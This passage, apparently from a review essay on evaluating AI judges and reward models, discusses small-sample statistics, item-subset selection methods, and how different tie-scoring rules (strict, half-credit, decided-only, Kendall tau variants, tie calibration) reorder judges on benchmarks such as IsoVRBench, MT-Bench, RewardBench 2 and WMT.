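For example, 100 pairs built from 20 prompts, with a ρ of 0.3, carry as much information as about 45 independent pairs. MT-Bench's roughly 3,000 votes come from only 80 questions, so its margin of error is probably much wider than it would be with 3,000 independent votes.

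Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by repeatedly drawing 100 maths problems from a benchmark with many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the grouping and were three times as large as ordinary ones on one reading-comprehension test. But calculating them requires estimating the variation between groups from the sample, which may contain very few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, which is a similar correction, coverage rose only to 85% with 10 templates. Estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions worked better, with coverage of at least 93%.

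A random slice can also contain too few items from a small category. RewardBench 2 gives each of its six domains the same weight, but a random slice of 100 items would contain only five or six from the Ties domain. If a judge got 80% of such items right, and each was scored as right or wrong, its score on five of them would have a standard error of 18 points. After dividing by six, that one domain would still add an error of 3 points to the average. Drawing a fixed number of items from each domain avoids this. If a benchmark uses a median split, recalculating the median for each slice adds further error.

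The normal approximation is also less accurate for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 right, the ordinary interval has zero width, as if the judge's accuracy were known to be exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. For 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%, which is close to the ordinary interval. So at 100 items, the choice of interval matters much less than whether the items are independent. To compare two judges on the same small set of items, Bowyer et al. recommend a Bayesian method that uses the pairing.

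Prompted judges can also give a different verdict when asked again. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Asking each question several times shrinks only the second part. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats reduce the variance much less for a judge that almost always gives the same verdict. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, just to get steadier scores, because this can change the judge's accuracy and increase the variation between questions.

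### Random slices and chosen ones

All these formulas describe random slices, but many researchers have tried to do better by choosing items that predict the full score. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 chosen questions to estimate language models' accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with an average error of under 2 points. For a model with 80% accuracy, a random slice of 100 questions would be off by about 3 points on average.

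Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) later found that the choice of items matters less than this suggests. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, they compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per new model. A random sample did better than most of the carefully chosen ones if a regression, fitted to earlier models' results, turned the answers into a predicted score. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with taking the mean of the sample. When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods did no better than the simple mean, though one that corrects the regression's bias still helped modestly. This is a serious weakness for choosing a judge, because the newest candidates are often the strongest.

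Yauney and colleagues likewise found random sampling competitive with methods for selecting items from about 250 items upwards. With 10 items, the best selection method could reliably separate models 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, while the other methods, including random sampling, needed gaps of almost 15 points.

More recent evidence also favours choosing the items. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) selected questions whose results tracked the overall score without duplicating one another, and fitted a more flexible regression. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this predicted both scores and rankings better than previous methods, but it did poorly with results from very few earlier models. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites a study by Cordero Encinar and colleagues in which choosing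 items actively with a Bayesian method beat the simple mean even for stronger models.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BestRand. It draws many random subsets, runs a few cheap models on a shared pool of items, and keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The table shows the average error in points on 44 text benchmarks.

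| Share of items kept | Random | tinyBenchmarks | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 6.27 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.26 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.85 |

Random subsets usually did well but occasionally produced large errors, and BestRand mainly removes these. Ling and colleagues attribute the large errors to the similarity between models. If a subset happens to contain easy items, almost every model scores too high on it, so testing more models doesn't average the error away. An error shared in this way barely affects a ranking, so average error is an imperfect guide to how well a method would rank judges.

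Applying these methods to judges also requires data that may not exist. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that earlier prediction methods need item-by-item results from other models on a common set of items. A published leaderboard with only total scores isn't enough.

### Metric Match and the reliability of a single judge

Metric Match (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a method designed for AI judges, estimates how well a judge's ratings correlate with human ratings when people can label only 5 to 50 items. First, the judge and several other language models rate every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's average correlation with the other models is closest to its value on all the items. People label only that subset. The method works if a subset that represents the judge's agreement with other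 models also represents its agreement with people.

The researchers tested Metric Match on 15 sets of human ratings from four datasets, including SummEval. They cut each dataset to 300 labelled items and treated the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings on all 300 as the true value. Five models each served as the judge, giving 75 combinations, and each combination had 40 trials per labelling budget. The baselines were random selection, sampling evenly across the judge's scores, and random selection with a bias correction. Averaged over four measures of correlation, Metric Match had an error 18.7% lower than random selection and needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same error.

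The benefit in any single study is less certain. Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, but it beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it won between 47% and 53% of trials, depending on the measure. Much of the advantage probably comes from avoiding very bad samples, as with BestRand.

Unell and colleagues' method chooses a subset of items to suit one judge, and they don't address how to select the best of several. Using it to compare five judges could produce five different subsets. People would then have to label more items, and the comparison would lose most of the benefit of testing judges on the same ones. A single random sample shared by all five may well rank them better, even if it estimates each judge's reliability less precisely.

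### When a small sample is enough

Studies of judges use small samples for different reasons. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* checked 100 completions to show that a judge's scores were sensible, not to rank judges. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested ways of predicting when a panel of judges would be wrong. They held out a fifth of each benchmark for testing, which left 40 items from a benchmark of 200 and 83 from one of 419. On the 40 items, their method gave a wrong verdict a higher risk score than a right one 63% of the time, against 60% for the best alternative. The standard deviations across five trials were 7 and 12 points, so this result is weak evidence about which method is better. On Chatbot Arena, with 3,465 test items, the standard deviations were about 1 point or less.

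Cost is the strongest argument for a small sample. Unell and colleagues assume that a medical expert costs $500 an hour and takes five minutes per label, or about $42 per label. At that price, 100 labels would cost about $4,200, and labeling the 970 items in the worked case would cost about $40,000. They report that Metric Match saves $1,041.67 on a medical dataset because it needs 25 labels instead of 50.

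Large differences between judges also show up in small samples. If one judge has an accuracy of 80% and another 60%, and they differ on 30% of items, about 50 items are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. A small subset is therefore a good way to eliminate bad judges. Salinas and colleagues did this with 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings. They tested all of them on a ninth of the items, the best third on a third of the items, and the best ninth on the full set. Each round took the same number of judgments, so the whole search took a third as many as testing every combination on the full set. The first round can eliminate a good judge by chance, but the search only has to find one of the best judges.

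When experts are expensive but judges are cheap, researchers can also rank two judges by labelling only the items on which they disagree. If each pair has one right answer and the judges always choose a side, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree. In the worked case, both judges could rate 970 unlabelled pairs, and experts would need to label only the 194 or so on which they disagree. That would cost about $8,100 and measure the 4-point gap as precisely as labelling all 970, although it wouldn't show how accurate either judge is. An existing benchmark already has labels, so using a slice of it saves only the cost of running the judges.

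## The same verdicts scored under different tie rules

Comparing two judges only on the pairs where they disagree works if both always pick a winner, but many judges don't. A judge that rates answers one at a time can give two answers the same rating, and a judge that compares them directly can declare a tie. The evaluator then has to decide how to score those pairs. The effect of that choice is unusually easy to measure because the judge's verdicts stay the same.

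### What each tie rule rewards

A reference tie means that the human raters preferred neither response, and a judge tie means that the judge preferred neither. The judge can declare a tie even when the raters preferred one response, so a benchmark with no reference ties can still produce thousands of judge ties.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that, on pairs with a winner, gets 40% right, gets 10% wrong and ties on 50%. Its score can be anything from 40%, if ties count as wrong, to 90%, if they count as right.

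| Tie rule | Formula | Score | What an unsure judge should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count as wrong (strict) | c | 40% | Always guess |
| Ties count as half right | c + t/2 | 65% | Guess if it has any idea at all |
| Ties left out (decided pairs only) | c/(c + w) | 80% | Tie on the hard pairs |
| Ties count as right (lenient) | c + t | 90% | Tie on everything |

A judge that never ties and gets 70% right scores 70% under all four rules. It beats the judge in the table if ties count as wrong or half right, and loses to it otherwise.

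The last column follows from a small calculation. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right about a pair. Under the strict rule, choosing a side scores 0.6 points on average and a tie scores nothing. With half credit, a tie scores 0.5, so choosing is still slightly better. If the researcher leaves ties out, a judge that is right on 80% of its other pairs does better to tie, because choosing here would lower its score on average. Under that rule, a judge that decided only the one pair it was surest of would probably score 100%.

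Of the four rules, only half credit leaves a judge's score unchanged on average if it breaks every tie with a coin toss. *IRPM* (2026), which trains a reward model to rate single answers, gives this as its reason for using the rule. Under the strict rule, the judge in the table could raise its score from 40% to 65% by tossing coins, which add no information about the answers.

Code can also set a tie rule unintentionally. If a benchmark always stores the better response first, a program that checks whether its score is "greater than" the other one counts ties as wrong, while one that checks for "greater than or equal to" counts them as right. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) found a similar effect in recommender systems, where breaking ties by an arbitrary fixed order instead of input order shifted a 0-to-1 ranking score by about 0.55 to 0.68.

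### Nine video judges and three rankings

The clearest case is *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine reward models on 8,000 pairs of generated videos. Each pair contains an original video and a version made worse in a known way, for example by shuffling its segments, holding frames so that the motion stutters, or using a weaker video generator. Each of the eight interventions has 1,000 pairs. The original is always the right answer, so the reference labels contain no ties. People who compared a sample of the pairs, and could declare a tie, agreed with the reference label on 347 of 360.

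Li and colleagues published one table that counts judge ties as wrong (the strict score) and another that leaves them out (the decided score). A half-credit score can be estimated from the two. For each intervention, the share of ties is 1 − (strict score / decided score), and the half-credit score is the strict score plus half that share. Ranks are in brackets.

| Reward model | Tie rate | Ties wrong | Ties half right (estimate) | Ties left out |
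|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3 (1) | 73.5 (1) | 73.6 (1) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7 (2) | 69.7 (2) | 69.7 (5) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 2% | 68.4 (3) | 69.4 (4) | 69.8 (4) |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 2% | 68.1 (4) | 69.0 (5) | 69.5 (6) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2 (5) | 69.5 (3) | 70.3 (3) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5 (6) | 67.0 (7) | 67.5 (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0 (7) | 68.6 (6) | 71.3 (2) |
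| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9 (8) | 61.2 (8) | 64.8 (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5 (9) | 50.1 (9) | 50.7 (9) |

VisionReward is 11.7 points behind PickScore if ties count as wrong and 1.6 points ahead if ties are excluded. Of the 36 pairs of judges, 9 change order between the two published rankings, which gives a Kendall's tau of only 0.50. The top judge and the bottom two keep their ranks.

With half credit, the judges from second to sixth place score within 1.1 points of each other. If two of them differ on 40% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.7 points, so even 8,000 pairs are too few to rank them reliably. The half-credit scores also treat the 78 pairs on which both UnifiedReward models returned no verdict as ties. Counting those pairs as wrong would lower each model's score by about half a point and put UnifiedReward-2.0 just behind VisionReward.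 The large gaps between these five judges in the strict ranking come almost entirely from differences in how often they tie.

Leaving ties out also means that each judge is scored on a different set of pairs. VisionReward does badly on the shuffled and stuttering videos and ties on about 42% and 44% of them, respectively, but it ties on only 3% of the pairs in which one of the weaker generators made the other video. Leaving out its ties therefore removes mostly hard pairs. Li and colleagues limit this effect by giving the eight interventions equal weight in the average. If every decided pair counted equally instead, VisionReward would score about 73.6% and match VideoReward for the highest score.

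The strict rule counts ties as wrong because a tie gives no ordering for a difference that people can see. That is a fair criticism of a judge, and the human results support it. But the rule also treats missing a difference as being as bad as getting it backwards. LiFT is right about half the time when it decides, but counting its ties as wrong gives it a score of 19.5% on a test where a coin would get 50%, which makes it look as if it strongly prefers damaged videos. Someone who used LiFT to choose between two videos, and picked at random when it tied, would do about as well as with a coin.

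One of the paper's findings also depends on the tie rule. Li and colleagues report that six of the nine reward models score at or below chance on shuffled videos, but only four do on decided pairs alone. VideoScore v1 rises from 49.5% to 55.6% and VideoScore2 from 38.2% to 54.0%. Giving half credit for ties also puts both above 50%. The main result depends less on the rule. The best reward model almost never ties, so it gets about 61% on these videos under any of the rules, while people got 100% of their sample right.

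### Where judge ties come from

Judges with few possible scores tie more often. Across the benchmark's 15,047 video clips, PickScore and VideoReward each produce about 15,000 distinct scores, so nearly every clip gets its own. LiFT produces ten and gives 40% of the clips a score of 0.9. If its scores for the two videos in a pair were independent, they would tie 25.8% of the time (the sum of the squared shares of the ten values). They actually tie 61.3% of the time because the two videos share a prompt and most of their content. Closely matched pairs therefore put judges with few possible scores at a greater disadvantage than unrelated outputs would.

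VisionReward is coarse for a different reason. *VideoScore2* (2025), the paper behind one of the nine models, describes VisionReward as combining the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. Two videos with the same answers get the same score, however different they look.

Prompted judges have the same problem if they answer with whole numbers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B rate each clip from 0 to 9. In small samples, Qwen tied on 47% to 54% of the pairs and GPT-4.1 on 17% to 20%. Asking Qwen for two decimals didn't help, because it used only nine different values. The researchers then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and the tie rate fell below 1% for both judges. Qwen scored 69.3% this way. With whole numbers, it tied on about half the pairs, so its strict score could not have been much above 50% even if it had judged every other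 pair correctly.

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu et al., 2026) found the same divide among 21 judges that score research proposals. Language models that had to give whole-number scores often tied on 40% to 60% of comparisons or more, while the two IdeaReward models, which give decimal scores, tied on about 1% or less. The benchmark gives half credit for ties, which is milder than the strict rule but still affects how the results look. On pairs based on peer reviews, GPT-5.5 scored 58.0% and the better IdeaReward model scored 67.8%. If a judge scored 58% while tying on half of the pairs, it would be right on 33% of all pairs and wrong on 17%. It would then be right on 66% of the pairs it decided, which is close to the IdeaReward model's score.

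Averaging repeated ratings also gives finer scores. In *IRPM*, averaging eight ratings per answer instead of using one reduced the reward model's ties from 8.2% of pairs to 0.47%.

*VideoScore2* tested its own model with whole-number scores and with decimal scores calculated from the model's probabilities. On one set of 1,822 video pairs, accuracy was 30.2% with whole numbers and 50.6% with decimals. The decimals put the model first of 12 judges, and whole numbers would have put it eleventh. Ties are the likely reason for the difference, but maybe not the only one, because decimals can reverse a verdict as well as break a tie. The formula multiplies the most likely score by its probability, so a 3 given with 95% confidence (2.85) beats a 4 given with 70% confidence (2.80).

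### Strict and lenient agreement for 12 judges

Girrbach and colleagues measured the gap between the strict and lenient rules for 12 judges. They took 5,000 prompts from a dataset used to train chatbots, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and had every judge rate the responses one at a time from 1 to 5. GPT-4 picked the chosen responses, so the scores measure agreement with another AI judge. The strict score counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response gets the higher rating, while the lenient score also counts ties. The gap is therefore the tie rate, and the formulas above give the other two scores. The table shows 6 of the 12 judges, with ranks among all 12.

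| Judge | Tie rate | Ties wrong | Ties half right | Ties left out | Ties right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 44% | 50.0 (2) | 71.9 (1) | 89.0 (1) | 93.8 (1) |
| Llama3 70B | 43% | 50.1 (1) | 71.4 (2) | 87.1 (2) | 92.6 (2) |
| GLM4 32B | 52% | 39.8 (4) | 65.6 (3) | 82.1 (3) | 91.3 (4) |
| Llama3 8B | 43% | 32.5 (7) | 53.9 (9) | 56.8 (9) | 75.3 (12) |
| Phi-4 14B | 62% | 29.4 (8) | 60.5 (7) | 77.8 (4) | 91.6 (3) |
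| InternLM2.5 20B | 69% | 16.9 (12) | 51.4 (11) | 54.5 (11) | 85.9 (9) |

Phi-4 and Llama3 8B are next to each other in the strict ranking, but they are very different judges. Phi-4 ties on 62% of the pairs and gets only 8% wrong, while Llama3 8B decides more often and gets 25% wrong. The strict score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how many pairs a judge gets right. The lenient score depends only on how many a judge gets wrong, so InternLM2.5 gets a high 85.9% even though it does hardly better than chance when it decides.

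The researchers also had the judges rate the same responses from 1 to 10. This changes the ratings themselves, so it doesn't test the scoring rule alone, but it shows what happens to pairs that were tied before. Every judge's strict score rose, by 9.4 points on average, and every lenient score fell, by an average of 8.2. The finer scale would therefore seem to make the judges much better in a paper that reported only strict scores, and much worse in one that reported only lenient scores. The half-credit score rose by only 0.6 points. For InternLM2.5, the finer scale added 17.4 points of correct verdicts and 17.8 points of wrong ones, so the extra decisions were no better than guesses. Llama3 70B did benefit, adding 11.1 points of correct verdicts and 4.3 points of wrong ones.

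### When people tie too

So far, the reference labels have always named a winner. If people also declared ties, a researcher can keep "tie" as a third class or remove the tied pairs. With three classes, an unsure judge should declare a tie whenever "tie" is the most likely label.

Zheng and colleagues scored verdicts both with ties and without them, in the second case using only votes where both judges named a winner. In the best-known result, removing ties raised GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 66% to 85% but didn't change its position relative to human raters. Other comparisons in the same tables do change. With ties included, the pairwise verdicts derived from GPT-4's single-answer grades agreed with people on 60% of first-turn votes, 6 points less than its direct comparisons. Without ties, both methods reached 85%. Removing ties therefore hides the main weakness of single-answer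 grading, that it produces more ties.

The votes from Chatbot Arena show the same compression. The number of votes is in brackets.

| Judge, compared with human votes | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% (3,066) | 87% (1,944) |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% (3,061) | 83% (1,567) |
| Claude | 53% (3,062) | 84% (1,475) |

GPT-3.5 and Claude swap places, though a difference of one point on about 1,500 votes is too small to mean much. The more interesting change is that GPT-4's lead over Claude shrinks from 11 points to 3. This happens because excluding ties removes the votes on which Claude failed to name a winner. Multiplying the percentages by the vote counts shows that GPT-4 named the same winner as the human voter about 1,690 times, and Claude only about 1,240 times.

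Some of those judge ties are verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 65% of the time. A judge that always picks the answer shown first would get credit for every human tie in one set-up and have no votes left to score in the other.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), which introduced VideoReward, also reports both kinds of accuracy for four judges on two benchmarks for video judges.

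| Judge | GenAI-Bench, with ties | GenAI-Bench, without | VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties | VideoGen-RewardBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 49.4 | 72.9 | 61.3 | 73.6 |
| VisionReward | 51.6 | 72.4 | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| VideoScore | 49.0 | 71.7 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| LiFT | 37.1 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 57.3 |

On GenAI-Bench, VisionReward scores higher than VideoReward when ties are included. When ties are excluded, VideoReward leads by only 0.5 points on about 1,270 pairs, so the two are level there. The change in ranking on VideoGen-RewardBench is much better supported. LiFT is 7 points ahead of VideoScore without ties, on about 21,000 pairs, but almost 3 points behind with them. This is probably because LiFT gives few distinct scores and so produces many ties, which count as errors wherever people saw a winner.

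Some judges, such as VideoReward, give decimal scores that are almost never exactly equal. When ties are included, the researchers therefore treat two scores as tied if they are close enough, and choose the cutoff that gives each judge its best result. This works badly when most labels are ties. On motion quality, a random judge scores 59.07% with ties, VideoScore 59.05%, LiFT 59.04% and VisionReward 59.03%. Without ties, the last three range from 51% to 61%. Their best cutoffs evidently made nearly every pair a tie, which is correct whenever people judged the pair a tie. Only VideoReward did better, with 66.0%.

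A fixed cutoff can also be too wide for a judge's scores. *VideoScore2* treats two videos as tied if a judge's scores for them differ by less than 5% of the judge's range. Under this rule, VideoScore v1.1 gets 16.79% on VideoGen-RewardBench, by far the lowest result of the 12 judges. The benchmark has 25,234 pairs, and Li and colleagues count 20,997 after removing reference ties, so 4,237 pairs, or 16.79%, are ties. A judge that tied on every pair would get exactly the same score as VideoScore v1.1, so the cutoff was almost certainly too wide for its scores. On the pairs with a human winner, Li and colleagues found that VideoScore v1.1 was right 57.4% of the time, which is much higher but still weak.

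### Several right answers

RewardBench 2 avoids human tie votes by asking questions with several correct answers. One of the 102 prompts in its Ties domain is "Name a color of the rainbow". Seven answers are correct, and a good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one of them.

The score combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red", "blue" and "green" scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, and the wrong answer "brown" 4.0. The lowest correct score is 0.6 above "brown", and the correct scores span only 0.4, so the model passes both checks. If "green" scored 4.1 instead, the model would pass the first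 check but fail the second, because "green" would be only 0.1 above "brown" while the correct scores would span 0.9.

Malik and colleagues give a reason from chatbot training. If the reward model strongly prefers "red" to "green", the chatbot has a stronger incentive to always say "red" than to avoid wrong answers, so its answers become needlessly less varied.

This test gives credit for tied scores, which the strict rule penalizes. A judge that gives every right answer a 5 and every wrong answer a 1 would pass both checks on every prompt, but it would tie constantly on pairs of acceptable answers that differ in quality. Judges also rank differently on this test than on the rest of the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest overall score in the published table, 84.1, but gets 81.2 in the Ties domain, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b is third overall and gets 90.6 in Ties.

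In the other five domains, prompted judges that rate the four responses one at a time often give several the same rating. Malik and colleagues extend half credit to larger ties, so a correct answer earns 0.5 if it shares the top rating with one other response, 0.33 with two others and 0.25 with three. This is again the average score from picking at random among the tied responses. The benchmark therefore rewards equal scores among correct answers but partly penalizes them between correct and incorrect ones, which is sensible.

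### Ambiguous labels and real equality

The usual argument for dropping ties is that the labels are ambiguous. A person may declare a tie because the answers are equally good, because both are useless or because the difference isn't worth working out. Zheng and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of how often people agree on ties. Human raters agreed with each other on 63% of 721 first-turn comparisons when ties were included, and on 81% of the 479 in which both named a winner. In the other 242, at least one rater declared a tie. If the percentages apply directly to these counts, both did so in only about 66 of the 242, or 27%. If raters declared ties at random and equally often, that share would be about 10%. People therefore agree on ties more often than they would by chance, but much less often than they agree on winners.

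Reference ties created by converting ratings into pairs are even weaker evidence of equality. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* notes that people can often see a subtle difference between two videos that received the same rating. Such a tie may only mean that the rating scale had too few steps, so it makes little sense to mark a judge wrong for noticing the difference.

Both points are good reasons to drop reference ties, but not judge ties. The labels in IsoVRBench are unambiguous because the original video is better and people can nearly always tell. Excluding the pairs on which VisionReward tied therefore removes its failures to detect a difference, not bad labels. Girrbach and colleagues exclude reference ties from their pairwise benchmarks because modelling ties isn't their topic, but they break judge ties at random.

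The case for keeping reference ties is that recognising equal quality is part of judging. The researchers behind VideoReward found that a reward model trained in the ordinary way, only to score winners above losers, often gave very different scores to videos that people considered equal. They therefore trained VideoReward with a formula that includes ties. For a pair with scores r_A and r_B,

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ · exp(r_B))

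and the same holds for B with the scores swapped. The probability that remains is the chance of a tie. With the value they chose, θ = 5, two equal scores give each video a 1 in 6 chance of winning and a 2 in 3 chance of a tie. The scores have to differ by about 1.5 before a win becomes more likely than a tie. Training on tied pairs therefore pulls their scores together, and the researchers report that tied pairs clustered near a difference of zero while clear wins kept large margins.

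If human tie votes are too noisy to test this ability, the test can use answers known to be equally good. For the rainbow question, "red" and "green" are equally correct by definition. Another option is to show the same response twice. Li and colleagues did this with people, who correctly called all 64 such pairs a tie, and Zheng and colleagues report that their AI judges always did so too. But identical answers are a very easy test, and a judge that passes it may still have an arbitrary preference between "red" and "green".

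The right rule for scoring a judge's ties depends on how those ties are handled in use. In best-of-N sampling, the system has to pick one answer. If it picks at random among those with the top score, half credit predicts how often it will choose correctly between two answers. If people review every tie, accuracy on decided pairs is more relevant, but only together with the tie rate. On IsoVRBench, VisionReward would send about 1,700 of the 8,000 pairs to reviewers and LiFT about 4,900. The strict rule suits a test of whether a judge can detect a particular difference, which is what IsoVRBench is designed to measure. It is a poor guide to which of two judges makes better choices when one of them ties often.

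## What machine translation research learned about ties and cut-offs

Machine translation researchers have been changing their tie rules since 2010, long before prompted judges existed. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems. Since 2007 it has also ranked the automatic metrics that score translations, based on how well their scores agree with human ratings. Some metrics are simple formulas, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Most of the newer ones are AI judges, either models trained to predict human ratings or prompted language models. WMT publishes the metrics' scores, so anyone can apply a new rule to an old contest.

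### Five ways to count the same pairs

WMT has usually used some version of Kendall's tau to test how well a metric scores single translations. A pair of translations of the same sentence is concordant (C) if the metric and the human raters score the same one higher, and discordant (D) if they score different ones higher. The rest are ties, either in the metric's scores only (T_m), in the human ratings only (T_h) or in both (T_hm). *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists the versions WMT has used, most of them named after the year they appeared, and proposes the accuracy measure in the last row.

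| Measure | Formula | Ties in the metric only | Ties in both | Used by WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ10 | (C − D − T_m)/(C + D + T_m) | Wrong | Left out | 2010–12, 2017–20 |
| τ13 | (C − D)/(C + D) | Left out | Left out | 2013 |
| τ14 | (C − D)/(C + D + T_m) | Half right | Left out | 2014–16 |
| τb | (C − D)/√((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | Lower the score | Left out | 2021–22 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | (C + T_hm)/(C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm) | Wrong | Right | From 2023 |

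The top three rows are the same tie rules used for reward models, but on a scale from −1 to 1. Doubling the strict, decided-pairs or half-credit score and subtracting 1 gives τ10, τ13 or τ14, respectively. WMT tried all three within five years and then went back to counting ties as wrong.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose people score six translations of a sentence 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Deutsch and colleagues use this case to compare metrics X and Y below. Metric Z is coarser and rarely gives translations different scores.

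| Metric | Scores | τ10 | τ13 | τ14 | τb | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Y | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 60% |
| Z | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 73% |

X makes one mistake in 15 pairs, by swapping the two best translations. Y gives different scores to four translations that people rated the same, which makes six mistakes. But τ13 ignores pairs that people tied, so it gives Y a perfect score and ranks it above X, while τb puts X slightly ahead. Z moves from last place to joint first if its ties are left out instead of counted as wrong.

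### How a metric could gain from ties

τb also has a loophole. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the formula becomes 0/0, and in practice such sentences drop out of the average. A metric can therefore avoid the hard sentences by tying on them. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with Metric-X, a model trained to predict human ratings. They sorted its scores into a small number of equal-width bins, which only removes information, and its τb went up by a large margin.

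The loophole affected a real ranking. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors in a translation and so gives only a few distinct scores, came first on the 2022 English–German data with a τb of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. However, MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences they shared, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296.

The table shows the results of applying six rules to the same scores, with each metric's rank out of 16 in brackets. GEMBA is a prompted language model, COMET-22 is another trained model, and the constant metric gives every translation the same score.

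| Metric | Pairs tied | τ10 | τ13 | τ14 | τb | Tie-aware accuracy | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.381 (1) | 0.385 (2) | 0.384 (1) | 0.270 (3) | 32.5% (9) | 60.5% (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.366 (2) | 0.371 (4) | 0.370 (2) | 0.258 (4) | 32.5% (10) | 59.4% (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | −0.459 (14) | 0.391 (1) | 0.171 (11) | 0.281 (1) | 58.2% (1) | 58.2% (4) |
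| GEMBA | 60.3% | −0.344 (13) | 0.324 (5) | 0.189 (9) | 0.209 (6) | 50.9% (4) | 54.5% (13) |
| Constant | 100% | −1.000 (16) | 0.000 (15) | 0.000 (15) | 0.000 (15) | 53.4% (3) | 53.4% (16) |

MaTESe ranks anywhere from first to fourteenth. Under τ10, breaking its ties at random would have raised its score by about 0.6, to about 0.15.

### Tie calibration

Tie-aware accuracy closes the loophole because it is always defined, but the table shows why it doesn't work on its own. The human scores were tied on 53% of the English–German pairs, so a metric that always ties comes third, ahead of GEMBA. Those scores come from professional translators who mark each error, usually deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In three quarters of the tied pairs, neither translation had any errors. Metric-X almost never gives two translations the same score, so it gets credit for almost none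 of these pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues therefore give each metric a margin, ε, within which two scores count as tied. Their procedure, tie calibration, lists the score differences between all pairs of translations. It then tries zero and each of these differences as the margin, recounting the five kinds of pairs each time to calculate the accuracy, and keeps the margin with the highest accuracy. No other values need testing, because the counts only change when the margin reaches the next difference. In the example above, a margin of 1 turns three of Y's six mistakes into correct ties but wrongly ties two pairs that Y had ranked correctly, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. X and Z do best with a margin of zero.

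After calibration, Metric-X is first and the constant metric last. The best margins are surprisingly wide, such as 0.11 for COMET-22, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Even Metric-X beats the constant metric by only 7 points. The researchers find this troubling for anyone who relies on metrics to compare single translations.

WMT adopted calibrated accuracy in 2023, as one of several measures.

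### Metrics that can't see the translation

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested the new rules in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They built three "sentinel" metrics, which a fair ranking should put near the bottom because they lack information they need. One takes only the source sentence as input, another only the human reference translation, and the third only the translation it has to score. The researchers made all three by training copies of a language model called XLM-RoBERTa to predict human ratings from earlier WMT contests.

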